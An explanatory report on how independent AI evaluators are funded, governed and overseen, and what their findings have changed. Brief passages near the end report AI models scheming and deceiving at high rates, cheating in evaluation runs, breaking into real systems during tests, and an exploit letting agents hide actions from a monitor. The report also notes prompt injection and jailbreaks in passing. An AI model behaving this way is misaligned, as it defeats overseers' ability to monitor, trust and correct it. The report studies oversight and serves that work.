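OpenAI gives reasonable grounds for some restrictions. Nondisclosure agreements let it share information it would otherwise keep secret, and its review is meant to catch factual errors and leaks. It points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such a review. These show that OpenAI approves some reports, but readers can't see any report it blocked or that an evaluator softened in advance. A contract could protect secrets just as well if it let the company remove specific confidential details but not veto the whole report. OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Apollo is a step towards this.

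Evaluators need their own rules for handling confidential information, particularly if they work with competing companies. METR's policy (2026) has six levels, from public to restricted to certain staff. It covers information about METR's funding, its relationships with AI companies, and access to unreleased models. Some of that information would help readers judge a conflict of interest, so it matters that METR also promises to disclose any conflict it hasn't been able to remove.

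A contract can hide who paid for a test. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that an agreement stopped Epoch from revealing OpenAI's funding until the o3 model launched in December 2024. At the launch, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2%, while earlier models had scored no more than 2%. OpenAI had already seen many of the problems and solutions, though it had verbally agreed not to train on them.

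According to a forum post that The Decoder cites, most of the more than 60 mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. Epoch admitted that it should have pushed harder for openness. This doesn't show that the score was wrong, and Epoch had kept some problems private to check it. But a verbal promise is hard for outsiders to verify, and readers needed to know about the funding when the benchmark appeared.

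### Who could pay instead?

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the companies promised to bring in evaluators but left open how to fund them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". There are five main ways to fund evaluators.

| Who pays | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
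|---|---|---|---|
| The company under evaluation | Apollo Research's contracts | income grows with demand | the evaluator may want to please its client |
| Donors | METR | no fee from the company | donors can leave, or have interests of their own |
| Government | UK AISI, with £66 million a year | no need to sell anything to developers | political pressure and limits on pay |
| A pooled industry fund | proposed, but not yet built for AI evaluations | the industry pays, but no company chooses its evaluator | companies may try to control the fund or leave it |
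| Insurers | a few insurers now offer AI policies | an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk | insurers may exclude the largest risks |

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or free model use because it wants the field to have stable funding, though some decline. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market rate because it thinks evaluators should be able to earn a living, as auditors do in older industries. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on evaluations of that company.

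METR relies on donations and refuses money from companies, including for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). A small part of its income comes from governments, including through a contract with the EU's AI Office.

Donations can also make an evaluator dependent. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a gift of $22.7 million in October 2026 from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which had given $8.5 million in April 2025. Epoch would probably have to shrink if that support ended. Several of METR's donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into reducing risks from AI. Xataka notes that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a prominent figure in that movement. Critics object to ties of this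 kind, though this one doesn't show that Anthropic influences METR.

More money won't immediately produce more evaluations. Barnes has written that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff because it needs people who understand the latest safety research. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR still can't hire enough researchers.

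A pooled fund would let AI companies pay for testing without choosing who tests them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be about $10 million to $50 million per company. Six companies would contribute $60 million to $300 million in total, enough for many AAL-2 audits, which Brundage and colleagues estimate at $1 million or more each. The shortage of evaluators would probably limit the work before the money ran out.

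Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. But a company that dislikes the results can stop paying into a voluntary fund. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar problem. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board's first six years, but the board still depends on Meta to add more. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that makes companies pay.

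Insurance has long been part of safety inspection. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. An insurer has good reason to want accurate inspections because it pays when something goes wrong. This incentive works for ordinary failures, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, but less well for a disaster that would bankrupt the insurer, since the insurer can't lose more than it has. Insurers could also exclude AI from their policies, as some have started to do.

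### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that payment and selection affect auditors comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to have their pollution audited, but they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year test of a different system in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

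The trial covered 473 factories in two cities, according to 3ie, an organization that funds studies of development programs. The researchers left 240 of them under the old rules. For the other 233, they changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent agencies measured the pollution again at a random sample of factories.
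- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate pollution, while the true figure was 59%, according to J-PAL, a research center at MIT. They reported that nearly three-quarters of factories were just below the limit, when only 19% were.

Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. This 80% drop implies that the rate fell from about 29% to 6%. The factories also cut their pollution by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the state later adopted the main parts of the system.

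This is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives, and the old arrangement resembles what many AI companies do now. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the overall result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the central pool. An AI fund that copied only the payment system might achieve less.

An AI evaluator's work would also be harder to check than a measurement of chimney smoke, because two honest teams can get very different scores from the same AI model if one finds a better harness. A second team could still rescore a random sample of saved transcripts, or repeat some tests with the original setup. That would catch careless or dishonest reporting, but it wouldn't show whether the original setup was good enough.

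Random assignment also needs adjusting. Gujarat had many auditors who could do the same job, whereas a specialist in AI deception can't replace a virologist. A fund could choose at random among the evaluators qualified for a particular test, but sometimes there might be only one. Finally, the factories faced a regulator and a legal pollution limit. More accurate AI evaluations may change companies' behavior less where no regulator can act on them.

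### Enron and the credit rating agencies

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company, and also earned millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work. Public companies still pay their own auditors, but Congress tried to make that arrangement safer.

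The warning about consulting applies to AI. Accenture's business with Anthropic is the clearest current example, but a small evaluator that sells monitoring software to a developer could have the same conflict. Kalkar and colleagues propose barring evaluators from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate. This ban would be harder on small evaluators than on large accounting firms, because small evaluators have fewer other clients.

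The comparison with Andersen is limited because AI evaluators have few agreed standards, whereas Andersen had detailed accounting rules to apply. This makes it harder to tell whether a favorable report reflects a conflict of interest or an honest disagreement about the evidence. Other experts may be unable to spot a biased judgment afterwards, which is a reason for stricter rules on conflicts of interest.

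Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues fear that AI companies could shop for evaluators in the same way. The White House Accord makes this easier because it doesn't define what counts as an independent auditor.

### Who would check the evaluators?

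Changing who pays doesn't ensure that an evaluator is competent. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program with a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity or alignment.

Kalkar and colleagues also propose proficiency tests for evaluators, like those that forensic laboratories use. Ideally, the testers would mix these into ordinary work so that evaluators didn't know which cases were tests. For example, the testers could train a small model to hide an ability and see whether a team finds it. This would be better evidence of skill than a written exam, though a planted fault may be easier to find than one that nobody expected.

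Both groups want a body modeled on the PCAOB. In Brundage and colleagues' version, it would be a nonprofit that sets standards, inspects audits and can revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would get its authority from government approval of its standards, and because it would be private, it could pay enough to attract experts. It could also ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access. Several governments would appoint board members, many of them from outside AI and auditing, to make it harder for any one government or industry to take control.

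Kalkar and colleagues divide the work among more bodies. Their system for independent verification organizations (IVOs) would work like this:

1. An **oversight body** decides which IVOs qualify for which kinds of work. It later reviews some of their evaluations, chosen at random or because of high stakes or credible complaints.
2. A separately governed **fund administrator** collects mandatory fees from companies and invites qualified IVOs to submit plans. It compares prices only among plans that meet the technical and security requirements.
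3. The company can object to the chosen IVO because of a documented conflict or lack of skill, but can't pick a different one.
4. If the company refuses to provide information, an **arbitration authority** makes a binding decision. The IVO can still report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion.
5. If the company disputes a finding, a **skilled IVO panel** with no part in the original work reviews it. A reserve in the fund pays for this.

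The IVO gets paid as it completes agreed stages, whatever it finds. It doesn't earn more for finding more failures, because that would give it a reason to exaggerate them.

This system would remove most of a company's influence over its evaluator. The main problem is speed. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between a leading lab's model releases, so a model could be out of date before the bidding, arbitration and review were over. The administrator could save time by approving several IVOs in advance and assigning one as soon as a model is ready. Most of these bodies also don't exist yet, and companies won't have to pay into the fund unless lawmakers require it.

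### Would licensing shut out small or critical evaluators?

Certificates, security checks and repeated inspections cost money. A large accounting firm can spread the cost over hundreds of clients, but a university team might do one evaluation a year. Strict rules could therefore leave the work to big firms that know less about frontier models and sell more services to their developers.

Both proposals try to avoid this. Kalkar and colleagues would let a small IVO use simpler procedures, such as written protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations, instead of a compliance department. Their fund would also pay for training and give grants to new evaluators. Small groups could specialize or join with others, as long as one organization took responsibility for the result. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation do limited tasks on an audit, and they see academics as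 a large source of new auditors. Security checks are harder to relax, because a thief could steal a model from a small evaluator as easily as from a large one.

Whoever controls the licenses could also use them to exclude critics. An official could call an evaluator biased because its findings embarrassed the government or a powerful company. Published criteria, written reasons and an independent appeal would make this harder. Kalkar and colleagues sensibly ask evaluators to judge evidence neutrally but don't expect them to have no opinions about AI.

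The best protection is to limit what requires a license. A government can reasonably require one for an audit that satisfies a legal duty or involves access to a company's secrets. Anyone should remain free to test a public model and publish the results. Otherwise, people like Reid Southen, the artist who tested Midjourney, would need official permission.

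## Where do academics, industry and governments agree on standards, and where do they differ?

In an early attempt to find common ground on standards, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton held an online workshop with Humane Intelligence, an evaluation group, on October 28, 2024. According to Stanford HAI, many of the speakers agreed that outside evaluators need more legal and technical protection, and that the field needs more standardized evaluations and shared terminology.

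The speakers from AI companies were Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face and Victoria Westerhoff of Microsoft. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence gave the keynote. Deb Raji of Berkeley and Mozilla and Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon spoke as researchers, and Jonathan Spring of CISA was the only government speaker. The other four speakers came from Bugcrowd, HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and the policy firm OpenPolicy. Nobody spoke for METR, Apollo Research or a government testing institute, so the discussion drew heavily on experience with software security.

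Carlini had tested ordinary software before moving to AI, and missed the clear rules software testers have for whom to tell about a flaw and when. After finding a flaw in an AI system, Carlini would write a paper and post it online. Ahmad said the number of evaluators was growing, but there was no framework for judging which ones were trustworthy in which subjects.

### What has become practice

Legal protection has improved, mostly through voluntary promises such as HackerOne's safe harbor and the EU's Code of Practice, but the US still has no general law. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the workshop that real examples of abandoned research would help the case for such a law. The Copyright Office had noted the lack of such examples in its ruling that month.

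**Standardization** has gone further. Evaluators can now follow the NIST draft, OpenAI's playbook or the guide from the international network of government institutes. The institutes had met in San Diego in late 2025, and UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which they agreed. Evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before designing it
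- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose between testing a model's best performance and its ordinary performance
- check quality, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to nonspecialists
- report uncertainty and use realistic test conditions
- consider different languages and cultures

These points cover good practice, and none defines a safe score. The institutes also recorded five open questions. AISI reports that institutes have since written about three of them: Singapore's about how to test whole systems, Canada's about what to publish, and France's about what to prioritize on a limited budget. The other two are how flexible report templates should be and whether every evaluation needs a risk model, a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm.

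Academics, industry and governments have made the least progress on **shared terms**. "Evaluation" and "grey-box" still have competing definitions. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, avoids the problem by using "third-party AI assessment" for evaluations, audits and verification.

### Four written positions

The most detailed industry position is the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It gives three reasons for a developer to bring in outsiders: to confirm its own tests, to challenge its conclusions with different methods, and to supply expertise it lacks.

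The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, wrote a standard called AEF-1 on the minimum conditions for independent work. It also published the September letter on embedded evaluators that Geoffrey Hinton signed. Besides the rules on ownership and payment, the forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for several evaluators at each company, direct contact with its board, and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. People with very different worries about AI endorsed these conditions, including Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts superhuman AI.

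Researchers who want more attention to everyday harms set out their plan in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues. The table compares these three positions with the government institutes' position.

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | AI Evaluator Forum | Kalkar and colleagues | Government institutes |
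|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks? | mainly severe, large-scale ones | a range of priority risks | everyday harms as well as catastrophes | depends on the purpose |
| What to test? | models and systems, with different methods | systems, incidents and company practices | systems where people use them | systems too, but methods are unsettled |
| Who picks the method? | the assessor, when the aim is to challenge the developer's conclusions | the evaluator | the evaluator, within minimum standards | the evaluator, who should explain the choice |
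| Is it compulsory? | "where appropriate" | all frontier developers should do it | yes, for high-risk uses | no joint position |
| What to publish? | undecided, but protect sensitive information | findings and evidence, with limited redactions | a short public statement | methods, with exceptions still under debate |

All four want independent judgment, but they define it differently. The Frontier Model Forum says a company's own staff can sometimes do an "open-ended assessment" if they are separate enough from the team that ran the original tests. The AI Evaluator Forum would not call that third-party work.

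The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, has critics too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many of the Forum's twelve members have ties to the AI industry or to its wealthy donors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looks for loopholes in the standard. Its checklist covers staff on an evaluation who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, but misses people who have just left or hope to join. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

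In November, METR assessed Anthropic with a team that included someone who was discussing a job there, yet it answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the job discussions elsewhere, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures, but the checklist didn't flag them. AEF-1 also forbids the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly forbid a rival developer from doing so. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds. The EU's rules for appointed experts, which consider recent contracts with any AI provider, are closer to what Bak-Coleman wants.

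### Catastrophic risks or everyday harms?

Kalkar and colleagues compare eight US laws and proposals. The three that would require audits all deal only with catastrophic risks.

In comments to NIST, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) explains why the risks of general-purpose AI models need their own evaluation methods. A program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays takes one kind of input and produces a narrow range of outputs, so testers know roughly what can go wrong. People can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and some of the resulting harm, particularly in biology and hacking, could be sudden, large and irreversible. Evaluators have to work out how such harm might happen before they can design a test.

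CDT and Kalkar et al. answer that other harms are already happening. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) summarizes CDT's concern that industry proposals may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* also warns that the public would not trust a body that studied only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

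Comparing expected costs doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the property damage threshold in the Illinois law, and its yearly probability is between 0.01% and 1%. The expected cost is then between $100,000 and $10 million a year, though a real catastrophe could cost far more than $1 billion. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects 5,000 people a year, each of whom loses $2,000 in pay, also costs $10 million a year, and that figure is much easier to check.

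The two sides compete for money and lawmakers' attention more than for staff, because a virologist can't easily audit a hiring tool. Kalkar and colleagues also want to limit which uses are evaluated. They think a model may need an outside evaluation when it screens job applicants, but not when it drafts emails. Lawmakers would decide which uses qualify, based on factors such as how severe and reversible the harm could be. AEF-1 can serve both purposes, since one of the first evaluations to use it was Transluce's, which examined how models behave in conversations about mental health.

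### Models or systems in use?

Nobody in this debate claims that testing the model is always enough. The Frontier Model Forum told NIST that some risks depend on context and can be meaningfully assessed only in the finished application. The government institutes agree that evaluators should test systems, but have not settled on how. Raji went further at the workshop and wanted audits to also cover the people and institutions around a system.

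The practical argument for evaluating the model first is that one result can inform every product built on it and can be available before release. Kalkar and colleagues reply that such a result gives too little information about any particular product, so they would limit each finding to the setting tested. If 500 companies build on one model, 500 evaluations could be needed, so they would require evaluations only for high-risk uses.

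Tests of AI systems and tests of their underlying models also need different access. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends accessing the system as its users do, in conditions close to real use. Tests of the underlying model often need a helpful-only version instead.

AI systems are often hard to investigate because no single organization has all the information. The developer knows how it trained the model, while the business using it has the logs and complaints. Kalkar and colleagues describe a similar problem at Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside software company for data about its own automated system. When the state auditor asked for records, the agency did not supply complete data on time, which delayed later audits. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore require AI developers to share information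 with anyone officially evaluating a product built on their models.

### Fixed methods or the evaluator's choice?

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft*, an outline for a general standard on AI testing, leaves out detailed instructions on methods because the methods are changing fast. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) gives a different reason for giving evaluators freedom, arguing that outsiders will find the important risks only if nobody restricts what they investigate or how they describe the results.

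For some kinds of work, companies accept that outside evaluators can use different methods from the developer's. The Frontier Model Forum says conclusions are more convincing when independent groups reach similar ones by different methods. Replication, however, requires the outsider to copy the developer's prompts and scoring exactly.

Letting evaluators choose their own methods makes results harder to compare, as the Frontier Model Forum also points out. It could also let an evaluator pick a method that makes a client look good. Kalkar and colleagues want a standards body to approve testing methods and set rules for reporting uncertainty. They would also require evaluators to write down their plan before testing and document any changes. This last requirement seems the most useful for now, because it leaves evaluators free to choose their methods.

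### Voluntary or mandatory?

The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to bring in outside evaluators when this is most likely to be useful. A fixed legal schedule could waste scarce evaluators' time on minor updates. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), gives an example of a mandate that seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do, a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of hiring tools. CDT also worries about "regulatory moats", or rules that protect large companies by making it expensive to compete with them.

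The argument for making evaluations mandatory is that a company can refuse a voluntary one or limit what the evaluator sees. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that companies currently grant access one release at a time, under nondisclosure agreements.

Companies have disagreed for years about what the law should require. NTIA's *Facilitate internal and independent evaluations*, from March 2024, cites a comment in which Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release. The accounting firm PwC preferred requiring companies to disclose any outside assurance or explain that they had none, which is close to what California and New York now require. More recently, Broadband Breakfast reported that OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER AI Act.

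Governments are divided too. The EU and Illinois have binding rules, while the White House relies on promises. Britain is trying to develop a market for AI assurance, and the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, its technology ministry, identifies problems with quality, skills, access to information and innovation. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that nearly 30 countries have supported a statement calling for independent evaluations, and that California's governor asked experts whether embedded evaluators should be compulsory.

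A law that requires testing a model does not, by that alone, require anyone to fix the problems the tests find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says outside testers can't change what companies do "without a complementary suite of tools".

### Are safety and security one field?

At the workshop, Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd said that software researchers tend to say "security" where AI researchers say "safety". Ilona Cohen of HackerOne described AI security as protecting AI systems from the world and AI safety as protecting the world from AI.

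Hidden instructions in an email that make an AI assistant leak its user's files are a security problem under Cohen's definition, while dangerous medical advice given in answer to an honest question is a safety problem. Many failures involve both. For example, an attacker who uses a jailbreak to get instructions for a weapon defeats the system's protection and then threatens other people.

Spring and McIlvenny wanted to handle AI flaws much as companies handle software flaws, since the reporting channels and habits already exist. Chowdhury thought AI evaluation was more complicated, because models give variable answers and it is hard to identify the harm or its cause. Each side has a point about a different stage. One reporting system could receive both kinds of flaw, but fixing a biased model takes different skills from closing a security hole.

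McIlvenny urged the workshop to spend less time on definitions and more on repairs. That is good advice for engineers, but in law the distinction can decide whether a researcher facing a lawsuit is protected. Geiger therefore wanted legislation to name bias, discrimination and harmful output explicitly.

### How much should evaluators publish?

The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want companies to allow the release of findings and evidence. Companies could redact material only temporarily and only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy or intellectual property. Canada's institute also favors openness by default. The Frontier Model Forum puts more weight on secrecy and says the field still needs rules for sharing findings without exposing commercially sensitive information.

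Kalkar and colleagues would give different readers different amounts:

- **The company and the oversight body** get the full report, and so does a regulator or court if the company has to correct something.
- **Panels that settle disputes** get the parts relevant to their case.
- **A business that uses the model** gets the results for its own product, without the developer's secrets.
- **Standards bodies and policymakers** get anonymous trends from many evaluations.
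- **The public** gets a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations.

The plan would give regulators more than the redacted report that Illinois officials receive. But it would give the public less than the AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for, even though Chowdhury contributed to the plan and signed the letter. The plan also depends on a competent oversight body reading the full reports. Until one exists, detailed public reports are the better choice, because other researchers can at least look for mistakes.

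### Is it too early for standards?

The science of evaluation is still weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make a test's results informative beyond its specific settings. A premature standard could lock in a poor method and give people false confidence in any model that passes. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), written with CDT, describes current assurance work as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

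Companies already use evaluations to decide what to release, and lawmakers have started to require audits. Waiting for better science would let each company base its release decisions on whatever methods it prefers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest separating what evaluators can already measure reliably from what they can't, and adding requirements as methods improve. Other fields ask for evidence that a method works. For example, guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers checking computer predictions of a reactor's behavior against experiments.

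Much of the disagreement disappears if people distinguish rules about evaluators' conduct from pass marks for models. Evaluators can disclose a job offer, write down a plan or report uncertainty without better science, but a pass mark requires a reliable measurement. If a law had banned any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed at 11.3 hours or failed at 71, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. A rule requiring METR to publish both figures and explain the difference would still have worked.

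## What have outside evaluations changed?

Rules for evaluators are worthwhile only if evaluations affect what companies do. A company can respond to an outside finding by fixing a flaw, improving its own methods, or delaying or canceling a release. Each response takes different evidence to verify. A second test can show whether a flaw is gone, but showing that a finding delayed a release requires knowing what the company would have done otherwise, and usually only its staff know that.

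### Named and unnamed companies

The best-measured case is Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of photographs of members of parliament. The products did worst on darker-skinned women. The auditors told the companies, then published the results, naming the companies.

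Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The three companies named in the first audit had all released new versions within seven months of it. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos 22.5%. Their overall error rates were 8.7% and 6.6%, well above those of the three companies named in the first audit.

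This comparison is weaker than it looks because there were no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% at the time of the first audit, it would have fallen by about 19 points without any public naming, more than the smallest fall among the named companies. There were only five companies, and nobody chose them at random, as researchers did with factories in the Gujarat pollution trial. The named companies also knew the benchmark and could have tuned their products to photographs like those in it. Buolamwini had led the first audit, so she had an interest in showing that it worked.

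Even so, the audit probably had an effect. The updates came quickly, and results improved most for the group the audit had highlighted, although that group also had the most room for improvement. Conditions were unusually favorable because the auditors could use the products without an invitation, measure a clear error rate, and repeat the test later. Evaluators inside a frontier developer rarely have all of these advantages.

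### Flaws in current systems

Frontier developers have fixed many of the flaws that outside testers found, but often only the developer has confirmed the fix. In the OpenAI monitoring pilot, for example, one exploit could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times. Only OpenAI has publicly confirmed that it is fixed.

Sometimes preparing for an evaluation reveals a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR when they found the set containing the fourth case of a Claude model breaking into a real system during a test.

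Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. METR didn't have to spot anything itself, but without its involvement Anthropic might have gone on believing there were three cases.

### A better method: the gpt-oss review

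The outside review of gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI retrained to find the worst case, left an unusually detailed record of what reviewers asked for and what they got. METR (2025), one of the reviewers, read a draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on an older model, then met with the researchers.

OpenAI kept the scope narrow. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could get. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

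METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Two of the urgent ones concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA. A new model's ProtocolQA score could therefore be important in deciding whether it had reached "High", the danger level in OpenAI's policy that the review was about.

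| What METR asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable scores | fixed problems that had made scores too high, and retested all the models |
| Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA | added laboratory procedures with errors that o3 had inserted on purpose |
| Show how biology and hacking scores change with more computing per answer | published this for one test |
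| State what computing power, skill and data the attacker would have | defined the attacker in its paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Give clear criteria for "High" | described a "holistic process" and published no thresholds |

METR counted the first five as implemented and the last as partially addressed. OpenAI implemented three of the other 11 recommendations. Overall, it followed five of METR's seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of its six suggestions for further tests, perhaps because new tests take longer to run. An appendix to OpenAI's model card lists which recommendations were implemented and which were not adopted. OpenAI says it incorporated nine of the 17, while METR's table adds up to eight.

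The missing criteria matter more than the difference in counting, because a more accurate ProtocolQA score is of limited use to outsiders who don't know what score would count as "High". When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. OpenAI treats earlier drafts of its paper as confidential, so it also had METR remove a reference to one from the discussion of this point.

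The review clearly improved OpenAI's experiments. It's much less clear whether any result of those experiments would have stopped the release.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed sections of these reports three times between May and November 2026. Each time it agreed that the risk was low but found problems with Anthropic's case.

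The first of these reviews, METR (2026), covered the danger of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research a lot before it could do all of the work. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the immediate effect was to improve the account of the risk without changing the decision.

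The October review is about misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from such misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring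 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the models are safe mainly because of what they can't do, the conclusion gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic lists a related limitation in its own report: abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. METR's agreement in October is therefore poor evidence about a model released in December.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR reports that Anthropic's comments did not change the review's conclusions. This is to Anthropic's credit, given how critical the review was. Any effect of the review on Anthropic's methods should be visible in its next risk report.

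In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement matters more in practice than one about survey questions, because a company that misjudges a warning threshold may take precautions too late.

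### Has an outside finding delayed a release?

OpenAI has written that outside assessments shaped its decisions about releasing models. Its examples are improved methods and additional evidence, and none involves a delayed release.

The closest public case of an outside evaluation postponing a launch is probably in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research tested an early version, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against deploying it even inside the company. Anthropic kept training the model and released a later version. Developers normally continue training after such an early test, so this looks more like Anthropic fixing a flaw before launch than delaying the release.

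The clearer cases of delay came from companies' own decisions. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards for alignment. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

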